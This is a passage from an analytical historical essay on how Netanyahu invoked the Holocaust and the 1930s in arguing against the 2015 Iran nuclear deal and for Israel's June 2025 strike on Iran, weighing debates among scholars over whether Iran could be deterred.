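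If Netanyahu was trying to win votes, his warnings should have clustered before Israeli elections, and if he was pressing Washington, they should have clustered before American decisions. Leslie's yearly totals cannot separate the two motives, because Israel held elections in 2013 and 2015, which were also years of major negotiations with Iran, but a weekly count might. The records of the forum of eight, which should open in the early 2060s under Israel's 50-year rule, would show whether he ever asked for a vote that he expected to win. Even these records might not settle whether he meant to attack, because the ministers leaked, and if he was bluffing Washington he would have needed to convince them too.

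## Iran, 2013–2018: the nuclear deal and whether Iran could be deterred

In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president, and that November his government reached an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers. Iran froze much of its nuclear work in return for modest relief from sanctions while the two sides negotiated a lasting deal. It also got rid of the medium-enriched uranium on which Netanyahu had based his red line at the UN a year earlier. Netanyahu opposed the agreement anyway. For the next five years he used the comparison with the 1930s mainly to persuade foreigners, above all the US Congress, to reject a diplomatic settlement.

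Netanyahu had already dismissed Rouhani in October 2013 as a "wolf in sheep's clothing" who served the same creed as Ahmadinejad. Judis (2013), in *Netanyahu's Shockingly Bad Iran Speech*, replied that Iran's presidents had differed considerably. In May 2003 one of them, Mohammad Khatami, had sent Washington a proposal to disarm Hezbollah, stop supporting the Palestinian group Hamas and accept intrusive inspections if the United States dropped its sanctions and stopped seeking to overthrow the regime. The Bush administration ignored it. American officials later disagreed about whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, stood behind the offer. Judis acknowledged that Netanyahu might still be right about Rouhani.

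### The speech to Congress

Netanyahu addressed both houses of Congress on 3 March 2015, when negotiators were close to a framework agreement and Israel's election was two weeks away. The Republican House Speaker, John Boehner, had reportedly invited him without consulting the White House, and more than 50 Democrats stayed away, according to The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu Speech*, which reprints most of the speech.

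Netanyahu told members of Congress that Iran's nuclear program "could well threaten the survival of my country". He compared Khamenei to Haman, the official in the Book of Esther who plots to kill the Jews of Persia. He also gave his American audience its own reason to be afraid, saying that Iran was not "merely a Jewish problem", any more than the Nazis had been. The six million murdered Jews, he said, were a fraction of the 60 million people killed in the Second World War.

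Netanyahu spent much of the speech on the terms of the deal. He said Iran would keep thousands of centrifuges and would be about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Nearly all the restrictions would lapse after about ten years, he said, and Iran could then legally build enough centrifuges to produce material for a whole arsenal within weeks. He argued that Iran might therefore get the bomb either by cheating or "by keeping the deal". He asked the powers to keep the restrictions until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to annihilate Israel. He denied that the alternative was war. He said the powers would get a better deal if they kept up the pressure, and that if Iran walked out it would come back, because it needed an agreement more than they did.

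Towards the end he turned to Elie Wiesel, the Auschwitz survivor and Nobel laureate, who was sitting in the gallery. He said he wished he could promise Wiesel that the world had learned the lessons of history. He also said that the days when Jews "remained passive in the face of genocidal enemies" were over, and that Israel would stand even if it had to stand alone.

Obama replied the same day that Netanyahu had offered no "viable alternatives" and had made almost the same speech against the interim deal, which Iran had then kept. The day before, he had pointed out that Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to many thousands during a decade of sanctions. That was a good answer to the claim that more pressure would produce a much better deal, but it did not address the expiry dates, which worried many people who saw no resemblance between Iran and Nazi Germany. The comparison added the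 belief that the regime would never change, which makes any expiry date look fatal. It also made evidence of compliance nearly worthless, because if Iran could reach a bomb by obeying the rules, inspections showing that it obeyed them did not show that Israel was safe.

### Yad Vashem

The negotiators announced their framework on 2 April. Thirteen days later Netanyahu spoke at Yad Vashem on the eve of Holocaust Remembrance Day, and this time he said much more about the Nazis and much less about centrifuges. Netanyahu (2015), in *Holocaust Remembrance Day Address by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu at Yad Vashem*, recalled how the democracies had tried to appease Hitler. "Just as the Nazis" had aspired to crush civilization and annihilate the Jews, he said, Iran was striving to control the region and obliterate the Jewish state. He argued that the "bad deal" showed the West had not learned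 the lesson. His one concrete demand was that Iran dismantle a significant part of its nuclear program. He also described meeting Abraham Niederhoffer, an 85-year-old survivor from Romania, who had told him that it was his duty as prime minister to prevent another holocaust. Netanyahu replied that he saw his responsibility exactly that way.

He claimed that Iran "clearly states its plans to exterminate six million Jews here and elsewhere". That goes beyond what Iranian leaders had said, which was mostly that Israel must disappear.

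Israel's president, Reuven Rivlin, spoke at the same ceremony. In the text published by Yad Vashem (2015), he promised not to belittle any threat but added that "while we are prepared, we are not scared". He said Israelis had come "from Auschwitz, not because of Auschwitz", and that past horrors and present threats would not dictate their lives. Rivlin's office was largely ceremonial, and he did not have to decide Iran policy. But he showed that an Israeli leader could commemorate the Holocaust without treating Iran as the Nazis' successor.

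### From the agreement to the American withdrawal

Iran and the six powers reached the final deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and to admit inspectors, in exchange for relief from sanctions.

Congress had given itself the right to review the agreement, and the debate that summer grew ugly. Mike Huckabee, a Republican candidate for president, said the deal would march the Israelis "to the door of the oven". The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, denounced his language, according to KSL's *Holocaust memories sway 2 senators to support deal with Iran*. Another candidate, Senator Ted Cruz, called a nuclear Iran the one threat that could "kill 6 million Jews again". In September, 58 senators, including every Republican but only four Democrats, voted to advance a resolution rejecting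 the deal, two short of the number needed.

Netanyahu had therefore won over a majority, but most of them were Republicans, who already distrusted Obama's diplomacy. He may also have made it harder for Democrats to join them. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, said she had been near tears during his speech at the "insult to the intelligence of the United States".

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. Eight days earlier, Netanyahu had presented documents, stolen by the Mossad from a Tehran warehouse, showing that Iran had lied about its past work on nuclear weapons. Most of that work dated from before 2004, and inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump had called the agreement the worst ever negotiated and had promised during his campaign to get rid of it, so Netanyahu's presentation and earlier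 speeches probably did not determine his decision.

### The undeterrable regime

Behind the dispute over centrifuges lay an argument about deterrence, which has these steps:

1. The Iranian regime wants to destroy Israel.
2. A regime with such an aim does not fear retaliation.
3. Deterrence would therefore fail.
4. Iran must therefore never have the means to make a bomb.

The Forward's *The summer when arguments ended with echoes of the Holocaust* described Netanyahu's reasoning in much the same way. He thought the regime was irrational enough to use a nuclear bomb even though retaliation would destroy the Iranian state, so he considered any risk of Iran getting one too great.

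There is plenty of evidence that the regime aimed to destroy Israel. In 2014 Khamenei's official account tweeted that Israel "has no cure but to be annihilated", and the supposedly moderate Rouhani called it a "festering Zionist tumor". In an earlier speech, reproduced in *PM Netanyahu at Yad Vashem on Holocaust Remembrance Day*, Netanyahu said that people who thought such language was meant only for a domestic audience were deluding themselves, as others had about Hitler.

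Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied in 2015 that Iran had never spoken of annihilating Jews and that its own Jewish community had a seat in parliament. This is a fair point about Jews in Iran, but it would probably not reassure Israelis. A better objection is that wanting a state to disappear is different from planning to kill its people with a nuclear weapon. In September 2015 Khamenei predicted that Israel would not exist in 25 years and that until then "jihadi morale" would give Israelis no peace. He seems to have meant a long war of attrition, fought largely through groups such as Hezbollah. Judis quotes the analyst Kenneth Pollack, who noticed that Khamenei and other senior leaders spoke only of retaliating for an Israeli attack.

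### Would retaliation frighten Iran?

Much more depends on the claim that the regime would not fear retaliation. Its best-known defender was the Princeton historian of Islam Bernard Lewis, in the August 2006 article *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes*. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Lewis thought that Ahmadinejad and his followers believed the final struggle between good and evil had begun and would end with the return of the Hidden Imam, the messianic figure of Shiite Islam. For people who think this way, he wrote in a line that Israel National News quotes, "MAD is not a constraint; it is an inducement." He thought neither killing Palestinians along with Israelis nor an Israeli counterstrike would trouble them, because they believed Muslim victims would go straight to heaven.

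If Lewis was right, Israel's power to retaliate would make matters worse, but his evidence was thin. He relied on a schoolbook passage from Ayatollah Khomeini, the regime's founder, which he called revealing. The passage, as quoted in The American Spectator's *Iran and MAD*, begins with a conditional threat that Iran will fight the whole world of the "world devourers" if they wish to stand against its religion. Lewis also suggested that Ahmadinejad might have chosen 22 August 2006, the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to heaven, for a cataclysm. He said this was far from certain, and the day passed quietly. A contributor to History News Network's *Bernard Lewis* was "absolutely stunned" by Lewis's article.

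Lewis had also focused on Ahmadinejad, who could not have ordered a nuclear attack on his own authority even if he expected the end of the world. Khamenei commanded Iran's armed forces and had the last word on its nuclear program, and he remained in charge after Ahmadinejad left office in 2013.

Obama made the opposite case in a May 2015 interview with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg. In *What President Obama Thinks on Iraq, Iran and Israel*, Goldberg (2015) acknowledged sharing many American Jews' anxiety about the deal. He asked how Obama could consider Khamenei an antisemite, whose view of the world rested on a delusion, and still expect him to respond to incentives. Obama answered that being antisemitic "doesn't preclude you from being interested in survival", according to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project. When Goldberg objected that antisemitic European leaders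 had made irrational decisions, Obama said they may act on hatred "at the margins, where the costs are low", but that the costs for Iran were high and he intended to keep them high.

The writer Armin Rosen thought these remarks exposed a fundamental defect in Obama's understanding of the regime, according to Tikvah's *The President's Revealing Comments on Iran's Anti-Semitism* (2015). The Holocaust is a difficulty for Obama's rule, since Germany went on deporting Jews in 1944 while it was losing the war. It is not quite a counterexample, because the Nazis were not giving up their own survival to kill Jews, as Iran's leaders would be if they dropped a nuclear bomb on Israel. But it shows that a government can keep acting on a murderous hatred long after stopping would have been in its ordinary self-interest.

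The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had gone much further than Obama, arguing in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012) that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable. He wrote that "perfectly sane ayatollahs" made Iranian policy and wanted to survive like any other leaders. For example, they had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but did not try to when the European Union announced an oil embargo. He added that new nuclear states usually become more careful because they know they have become targets. China did after 1964, and in his view so did India and Pakistan.

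Waltz oversimplifies the history. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil and started a war that killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. The two governments did keep the fighting limited, which fits Waltz's narrower claim that nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale war. But there have been few such rivalries, and they are a weak basis for a forecast on which millions of lives depend. *Eight Reasons Why Waltz Theory On Nuclear Iran Is Wrong* (Mousavian and Afrasiabi, 2012), co-written by a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, called Waltz's advice "a dangerous fallacy" that rested on mistaken assumptions about Iran.

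Another critic, writing in The Federalist, an American conservative magazine, called the assumption that Iran's leaders cared about self-preservation "projection". The critic also asked what would happen if an even more radical government inherited the weapons 20 years later, a question nobody can answer by studying Khamenei's character. Olmert had worried about Syria for similar reasons.

The most persuasive reply accepts that Iran's rulers are rational, as Israel's army chief had said in 2012. The political scientist Steven David made this argument in *Armed and Dangerous* (2013), published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute. He argued that rational leaders who face the end of their regime have often tried to destroy their enemies as they fell. An Iranian government about to fall to a revolution or an invasion would have nothing left for Israel to threaten. David concluded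 that Israel could not rely on deterrence and must be ready to strike.

His argument does not depend on the Hidden Imam or the comparison with Hitler, and it is hard to refute. But if Iran's leaders would use a bomb only when they were about to lose power, the danger would depend on how secure they felt, and trying to overthrow them once they had a bomb would increase it. The argument is a reason to keep Iran from getting a bomb, but it also suggests that a stable nuclear Iran would be less dangerous to Israel than Netanyahu allowed.

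A regime that does not put survival first might still be deterrable. Louis René Beres and John Chain, writing for Oxford University Press (2012), distinguished a "crazy" state, which is wholly unpredictable, from an irrational one, which may value some religious goal above its own existence. An irrational state still has preferences, so an enemy can threaten whatever it values most. Beres and Chain thought Iran might be irrational but was not crazy. If they are right, Israel could deter Iran, but only if it knew what Iran's government valued most and could credibly threaten it.

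Netanyahu's proposals were hard to reconcile with the idea that Iran could not be deterred. He told Congress that the regime would return to negotiations because it needed sanctions relief, which means it weighed the consequences of its actions. He may have believed, as he had suggested in 2012, that Iran would bargain while weak and become reckless once armed, but he did not explain to Congress why its behavior would change.

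### What "never" requires

By 2015 Obama and Netanyahu both said that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about how close it could be to building one. Netanyahu wanted to remove most of Iran's nuclear equipment, arguing that know-how is useless without infrastructure: "A racecar driver without a car can't drive." Obama would accept some uranium enrichment if inspectors could give a year's warning of a rush to build a bomb.

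The Israeli journalist Ilana Dayan pressed him on this in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Ilana Dayan of Israel Channel 2* (2015). Israelis, she said, could not afford even a "three to four percent chance" that he was wrong, because the bomb would hit Tel Aviv first. Obama replied that the alternatives were worse. An attack, even with American help, would slow the program only temporarily, and without a deal nobody could verify what Iran was doing. He was right to compare one risk with another, since Dayan's standard would rule out every available policy, including bombing. (How small a probability can justify force is a separate problem, and partly a matter of arithmetic.)

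People who thought Iran undeterrable also disagreed about what to do. Lappin's *Bernard Lewis* reports that Lewis, in a lecture in Jerusalem, repeated that mutual destruction was an incentive for Ahmadinejad's circle but said that the only solution could come "from the Iranian people". Someone could therefore accept his claims about the apocalypse and still oppose an air strike.

### Israel's own arsenal

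Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but almost every outside expert believes that it does. Zarif said it had 200, while many independent estimates are closer to 90. Such an arsenal would let Israel threaten retaliation on a scale that no Jewish community could have threatened against Germany in 1938. In a chapter on the threat from Iran, David points out that even if Iran destroyed Israel's cities in an instant, Israeli submarines could still fire nuclear-tipped cruise missiles, so the attack would amount to "national suicide".

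Waltz thought that Israel's nuclear monopoly had caused the crisis and that Israel had bombed Iraq and Syria to preserve that monopoly. Judis found it hypocritical for Netanyahu to condemn Iran's "deceit and secrecy" when Israel had built its own weapons in secret and, unlike Iran, had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a hypocritical state can still be in danger, so Judis's charge weakens Israel's standing to complain more than the complaint itself. Waltz's charge is more serious because it suggests that Israel may have raised the alarm to protect its monopoly and not only out of fear.

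A defender of the comparison can answer that retaliation would not bring anyone back, and that Israel's nuclear weapons protect it only if Iran's leaders care what happens to Iran. The argument then depends again on whether those leaders fear retaliation. Netanyahu, like Begin, could hardly discuss Israel's nuclear weapons in public. The imbalance has lasted, and JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) still assumed that only Israel would have nuclear weapons of its own in any future war between the two countries.

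### Historians and survivors on the comparison

According to Dreifuss and Silberklang's *Yehuda Bauer*, Bauer, one of the founders of Holocaust research, left Prague with his family on the day German troops marched in. A week after Netanyahu read out the Auschwitz letters in 2012, Bauer wrote in *Iran is not Auschwitz* (2012) that the analogy was "false, demagogic and infuriating". But he saw a real similarity between Nazi antisemitism and the Iranian leaders' talk of a global Jewish enemy, and he believed Ahmadinejad would drop a bomb on Israel if he could.

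Bauer considered the comparison false because Jews had been almost powerless in the 1940s, when British and American officials treated them as a nuisance, but now had a state that was a regional power with military options. He feared that the analogy would lead Israel into a disastrous war, and wrote that "Bombing Iran, not Iran's bomb, could destroy Israel." Bauer also framed the choice as one of survival, but did so to argue against a strike.

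In a later interview, quoted by Gariwo, Bauer said that Netanyahu "doesn't know history". A Jewish state of half a million people in 1939 might have raised two divisions and perhaps a squadron of bombers, against a Germany with five million soldiers and about 6,000 military aircraft. Having a state would not have been enough to stop the Holocaust, and the difference now is how strong Israel has become.

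Robert Wistrich, a historian of antisemitism at the Hebrew University, defended Netanyahu in *Deadly comparisons*, published in The Jerusalem Post after an editorial in the newspaper had criticised comparisons between Iran and Nazi Germany. Wistrich denied equating the two regimes, but he saw a likeness between the Nazis' fixation on annihilating the Jews and what he called Iran's "apocalyptic anti-Semitism", in which a final reckoning with the Jews is part of a plan to redeem the world. He argued that Iran was also the first powerful state since Hitler's to make antisemitism official doctrine, and that, like Germany, it was seeking control of its region first. He thought the West was again giving way, as it had at Munich while Germany was still fairly weak.

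These are serious points about ideology, but Wistrich moved quickly from what the two regimes believed to what they could do. Germany in 1938 was a major industrial power that would conquer most of Europe within a few years, while Iran's economy was struggling under sanctions. Wistrich ended by saying that Israelis had every reason to trust their military strength, which comes close to conceding Bauer's objection.

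Rafael Medoff, who directs an American institute for Holocaust studies, made a more limited defence of the Auschwitz comparison in JTA's *On Iran, Auschwitz is relevant* (2012). He argued that two situations need not be identical to be worth comparing, and that the useful parallel was abandonment by powerful friends. In August 1944, days after the War Department said that its aircraft could not reach Auschwitz, 127 American bombers hit oil factories less than five miles from the gas chambers. The episode shows that an ally may call something impossible when it really has other priorities, but not whether the Americans were doing so in 2012.

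To support Netanyahu, Medoff also listed earlier Israeli leaders who had drawn such comparisons. In 1956 Golda Meir, then foreign minister, called the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, a "disciple" of Hitler. But Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, under Nasser's successor and without a change of regime. Israelis would have missed the chance for peace if they had taken Meir's comparison as a forecast that Egypt could never be trusted.

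Survivors and their families spoke on both sides of the 2015 debate, though those who opposed the deal were more visible. Several survivors, including some who had been in Auschwitz, gathered in New York to urge their congressman to withdraw his support, according to Israel National News' *Holocaust survivors, Dov Hikind oppose Iran deal*. In a letter published as JTA's *Iran Deal And Shoah Lesson* (2015), children of survivors wrote that Obama had forgotten the lessons of the Holocaust, or perhaps never understood them, and had appeased the enemy. People who sign letters and attend rallies are not a representative sample of survivors. In September, KSL reported that two senators had cited memories of the Holocaust as a reason to vote for the deal.

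## Iran, June 2025: the decision to strike

Iran kept to the nuclear agreement for a year after Trump withdrew the United States from it. It then dropped the limits one by one and by February 2021 observed none of them, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

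Before dawn on 13 June 2025, nearly nineteen years after Netanyahu first compared Iran to Nazi Germany, about 200 Israeli aircraft attacked more than 100 targets across Iran. Israel hit the enrichment plant at Natanz and killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards and nine leading nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, including Fordow, and a ceasefire ended the war two days later.

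### The speech of 13 June

Just after the attack began, Netanyahu (2025), in *Operation Rising Lion*, told an English-speaking audience that Israel was acting against a threat to its "very survival". His argument has six steps, which rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Iran has enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs | Inspectors' measurements |
| In recent months it has taken new steps to turn the uranium into a weapon | Secret Israeli intelligence |
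| It could have a weapon in "a year" or "within a few months" | An estimate that assumes Iran goes ahead |
| It would use the weapon against Israel or give it to allied armed groups | Iran's threats and past attacks, and the memory of the Nazis |
| It is negotiating only to gain time | A political judgement |
| Leaders who put off a war with such an enemy get a worse one | The 1930s |

Outsiders could check only the first step of Netanyahu's argument. From the fourth step on, he relied heavily on history, partly because intelligence could not establish what Khamenei would do with a bomb Iran did not yet have. Two sentences after estimating how soon Iran could build a weapon, Netanyahu recalled the Nazis' murder of the Jews and said that the Jewish state refused to be the victim of a "nuclear Holocaust". He never mentioned that Israel could retaliate, so he did not explain why deterrence would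 fail.

He had newer evidence on that question than in 2012. He said Iran had fired about 300 ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024, in its first direct attacks on the country. Almost everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons, and Iran attacked it anyway. But Iran used conventional warheads, and a government willing to risk a limited exchange may still be unwilling to risk its own destruction.

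Netanyahu also drew a different lesson from the 1930s than he had at the UN in 2012, when he said that clear red lines would have stopped Hitler without a war. In his June 2025 speech, he said that leaders who wanted to avoid war at all costs "got the worst war ever". He ended this part of the speech with "never again is now".

He described a leader's hardest decision as "to thwart a danger before it is fully materialized", which is nearly a definition of a preventive strike. Israel's ambassador Daniel Meron nevertheless told the Conference on Disarmament that the threat was "existential and imminent", in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*. (Lawyers dispute whether a weapon that might be a year away can meet the requirement of imminence.)

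Netanyahu blurred the same distinction when he cited the Bible for the rule that if someone comes to kill you, you should rise and act first. An editor's note to the transcript traces the saying to the Talmud, which applies it to a householder facing a burglar. The Talmud presumes that the burglar will kill anyone who resists, but the break-in is already under way.

### "Believe them"

Netanyahu said, "When enemies vow to destroy you, believe them ..." In May 1981, a few weeks before the Osirak raid, Begin had told a group of American Jews, "if an enemy of our people says he seeks to destroy us, believe him". The Jerusalem Post's *The Begin Doctrine* (2021), by a fellow of the Menachem Begin Heritage Center, presents this as one of Begin's main lessons from the Holocaust. In a fuller text, *I believe the lessons of the Holocaust are these*, Begin added that Jews must do everything in their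 power to deny such an enemy the means.

Begin and Netanyahu both treated an enemy's threats as proof of what he would do. Begin's statement of this rule is useful evidence about the 1981 decision to strike Iraq's reactor because he made it before the raid, although his cabinet had approved an attack in principle seven months earlier. If threats are taken as proof of intent, a government needs evidence only that the enemy is acquiring the means to carry them out, which greatly lowers the standard of proof for a preventive strike.

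The rule has some basis, since Hitler tried to do what he had threatened. But governments often threaten to destroy an enemy and then coexist with it for decades or make peace with it, as Egypt did with Israel.

Begin's second lesson was that Jews must help other Jews under attack and "never pause to wonder what the world will think or say". Netanyahu, however, cared a great deal what Washington thought and had already postponed the attack on Iran because of it.

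### How close Iran was

Netanyahu's figure of nine bombs was well founded. The IAEA estimated that, as of 17 May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, almost 50 percent more than in February. *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025) reports that this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. By the same measure, Iran had added enough material for about three weapons in a little over three months.

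The IAEA called Iran's production of highly enriched uranium a "serious concern" and noted that Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons making it. The agency had also lost track of Iran's stock of centrifuges and could not reconstruct the record. Just Security notes that on 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

Iran still had to turn the uranium from a gas into metal and build a device around it. The inspectors reported that Iran had made no uranium metal in the previous three months and had put no nuclear material into the metal production area at Isfahan, where the equipment was ready. But they could vouch only for the places they could visit.

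American intelligence agencies did not believe that Iran had decided to build a bomb. On 25 March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators on behalf of all 18 agencies that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI*). She also warned that a long taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding in Iran. According to the written assessment, quoted by The Cipher Brief, "pressure has probably built on" Khamenei to change his mind.

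Israel gave its allies a more alarming account. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* relies on an unnamed source to describe it, because the magazine had not seen the documents. About six years earlier, Iranian scientists had reportedly formed a secret "Special Progress Group" to shorten the time needed to build a bomb if Khamenei ordered one. Israel believed they had stepped up their work at the end of 2024, had hidden some nuclear material from inspectors, and were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force. Such a meeting might mean that Iran was starting to plan how to fit a warhead to a missile.

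American officials were not convinced that this showed a decision to build a bomb, according to *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025). Israeli officials apparently were not convinced either. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* (Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet) reports that a person they had briefed told The Washington Post they still believed Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. The same person did not think Israeli intelligence had distorted its findings, but accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running a mile with it". In the same article, Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there had never been a "smoking gun" to show that the scientists had broken new ground on the most suspicious parts of a weapon.

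Estimates of how long Iran needed differed partly because they measured different things. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the weapons analyst David Albright thought Iran could probably have made a rudimentary bomb in about six months if it had tried. According to Ynet (2025), CNN's sources put Iran up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. Netanyahu's estimate of "a year" or "a few months" was therefore reasonable for a crude device. But he said Iran could have one that soon "if not stopped", while the intelligence agencies would have said that this depended on Khamenei deciding to build one.

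CIA director John Ratcliffe thought the lack of an order to build a bomb hardly mattered. He compared Iran to a football team that had gone 99 yards down the field and would surely try to score. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli official, called the dispute "hairsplitting". Iran was certainly preparing the option of a bomb, and an outsider might not learn of an order in time. But the order does matter to anyone who hopes to deter Khamenei or bargain with him, because he would have to give it.

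Israeli officials had usually talked about how many months or years Iran needed to build a bomb. Once the war began, they talked instead about a "point of no return", after which Israel could no longer stop Iran from rushing to build one. Like Begin's warning about a hot reactor and Barak's "zone of immunity", this set a deadline well before the enemy would have a weapon.

### What had changed since 2012

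On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. It was the deadliest attack in the country's history, and Israeli intelligence had failed to foresee it. Hamas had called for Israel's destruction for decades, so "believe them" now seemed to follow from recent experience as well as from the 1930s. The attack also weakened two reasons for patience. Israelis could no longer assume that they would get a warning, or that an enemy who expected terrible retaliation would hold back. (What Hamas risked in Gaza is still weak evidence of what Khamenei would risk in Tehran.)

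One Israeli official explained the decision by asking what would happen if Iran rushed to build a bomb and Israel had no way to detect it. He told The Washington Post, "There is no safety zone left." A commentator in New Lines Magazine wrote in 2026 that the 7 October attack seemed to have implanted in Israelis the idea that only war could bring them security.

Netanyahu's ministers may not have needed much persuading to strike Iran. Four months before the Hamas attack, Israel Hayom's *Ministers' hawkish posture suggests PM would have votes to strike Iran* (2023) reported that a large majority of the security cabinet would probably approve a strike, unlike a decade earlier. Netanyahu had formed a government with far-right parties at the end of 2022. If the newspaper was right, he had the votes before 7 October but did not attack then.

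Israel was much better placed to attack by the end of 2024. It had crippled Hezbollah, whose missiles had been one of the main reasons to fear a war with Iran in 2012, and Syria's government had fallen. In October 2024 Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defences. Netanyahu then issued a general order to prepare a strike, according to Shih and colleagues. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* also dates the decision to late 2024 and says the army completed its first plans in January 2025. *The untold story of the Iran war* (Ilnai, 2025) reports that an Israeli official came away from separate meetings that month with the strategic affairs minister, Ron Dermer, and the army chief convinced that an attack was only a matter of time.

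By March, senior Israeli officials had decided to attack by June, with or without American participation. One reason was that Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. In April Trump summoned Netanyahu to Washington and told him that the United States would negotiate directly with Iran. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. Israel waited, then attacked the day after the deadline passed, although talks were still going on.

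"Consent" may be too strong a word for the American role. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Israel had acted unilaterally, and Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said of American participation that "we didn't ask and we won't ask", as Jewish Insider (2025) reported. Hanegbi's denial was misleading, because transcripts leaked in September show ministers discussing how Netanyahu had pressed Trump to bomb Fordow. Trump also did not stop the attack, American forces helped to shoot down Iran's retaliatory missiles, and American bombers later joined in. In 2012, by contrast, America's top general had not wanted to be "complicit" in an Israeli strike.

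### Could these changes explain the strike alone?

The defeat of Iran's allies and the weakness of its air defences explain the timing of the strike very well. A government that wanted to weaken a hostile rival would have attacked then, whatever it thought about the Holocaust. Shih and colleagues concluded that Israel was seizing an opportunity and was not reacting mainly to new intelligence. The dates support this conclusion. Netanyahu issued the order in autumn 2024, so a meeting between scientists and missile commanders that had yet to take place in June 2025 can hardly have prompted it. At most, the planned meeting strengthened the case for going ahead.

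Opportunity does not fully explain why Israel thought the attack was worthwhile. Barak told CNN that Israel alone could delay Iran's program by several weeks or perhaps a month, according to Arab News' *Only full-scale war or new deal can stop Iran's nuclear program*. On 12 June, officials told the security cabinet that Fordow would survive unless the Americans bombed it, that Iran would still have enriched uranium when the operation ended, and that hundreds of rockets would hit Israel, Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran* reports. In 2011, two senior ministers had withdrawn their support for a strike after hearing about the difficulties and likely losses.

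Netanyahu told the ministers on 12 June, "If we don't act, we simply won't be here." Anyone who believes that will accept heavy losses to delay an Iranian bomb even briefly. If the bomb is only one grave danger among several, a few weeks' delay hardly justifies exposing Israel to hundreds of rockets. But the ministers may also have voted yes in the hope that the United States would join the attack. When they met again on 13 June, after the first strikes, Dermer said that Trump was inclined to bomb Fordow "in the right timing". If they already hoped for this the night before, they could have accepted that Israel's strikes would gain only a short delay because American strikes would gain a much longer one.

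The leaked remarks are valuable because Netanyahu was speaking in private before a vote. The Yeshiva World's *May God Help Us* reports that Channel 13, an Israeli television station, did not explain how it got them and planned to broadcast them alongside an interview with Netanyahu. Someone may have chosen them to make him look resolute, and the full minutes should stay closed until about 2075 under the 50-year rule. The extracts in the news reports are about survival, military targets and the Americans, and none mentions the Nazis. The defence minister, Israel Katz, came closest to doing so elsewhere, when he told the generals before the attack that this was a defining moment "in the history of the Jewish people" (Ynet's *A defining moment in the history of the State of Israel*). As far as this evidence goes, existential-threat framing was part of the decision, but Netanyahu did not make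 the explicit Holocaust analogy until the speech he gave after the planes had left.

In *Discussions Before Iran War Indicate Nuclear Weapons Issue Was Less Pressing*, Anzalone uses the transcripts to argue that Netanyahu privately thought the danger was years away. Anzalone quotes him as warning that within a few years Iran would have tens of thousands of kilograms of "[nuclear]" explosives. The inserted word is almost certainly a mistake, because Iran had only about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Netanyahu was probably talking about the explosives that Iran's ballistic missiles would carry, a danger he also stressed in his public speech.

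Netanyahu also told the ministers that after Israel had destroyed some sites and killed some scientists, negotiations would take place "in a different reality". That fits badly with the 1938 comparison, since someone who really saw Khamenei as Hitler would not plan to resume talks with him. But in the following days, Netanyahu and other ministers discussed killing Khamenei and bringing down the regime, which would fit the comparison much better.

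### How much disagreement there was

The security cabinet approved the attack unanimously on the night of 12 June. According to Israel National News, Eyal Zamir, army chief since March, recalled presenting the plan himself and ministers voting by a show of hands. After the war he praised Netanyahu's leadership and called the operation a "masterpiece" of coordination between politicians and soldiers (Ynet's *IDF chief praises Netanyahu's 'masterpiece leadership' in war with Iran*).

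No serving security chief is known to have resisted the decision, whereas Dagan and Ashkenazi had resisted in 2010. The Economist found Israel's intelligence services united behind the war. It raised the possibility that political pressure explained this, but noted that the same services had clashed with Netanyahu over Iran before. Their agreement is better evidence that the military situation had changed than that his rhetoric had persuaded them, because they had heard it for years and rejected his conclusion.

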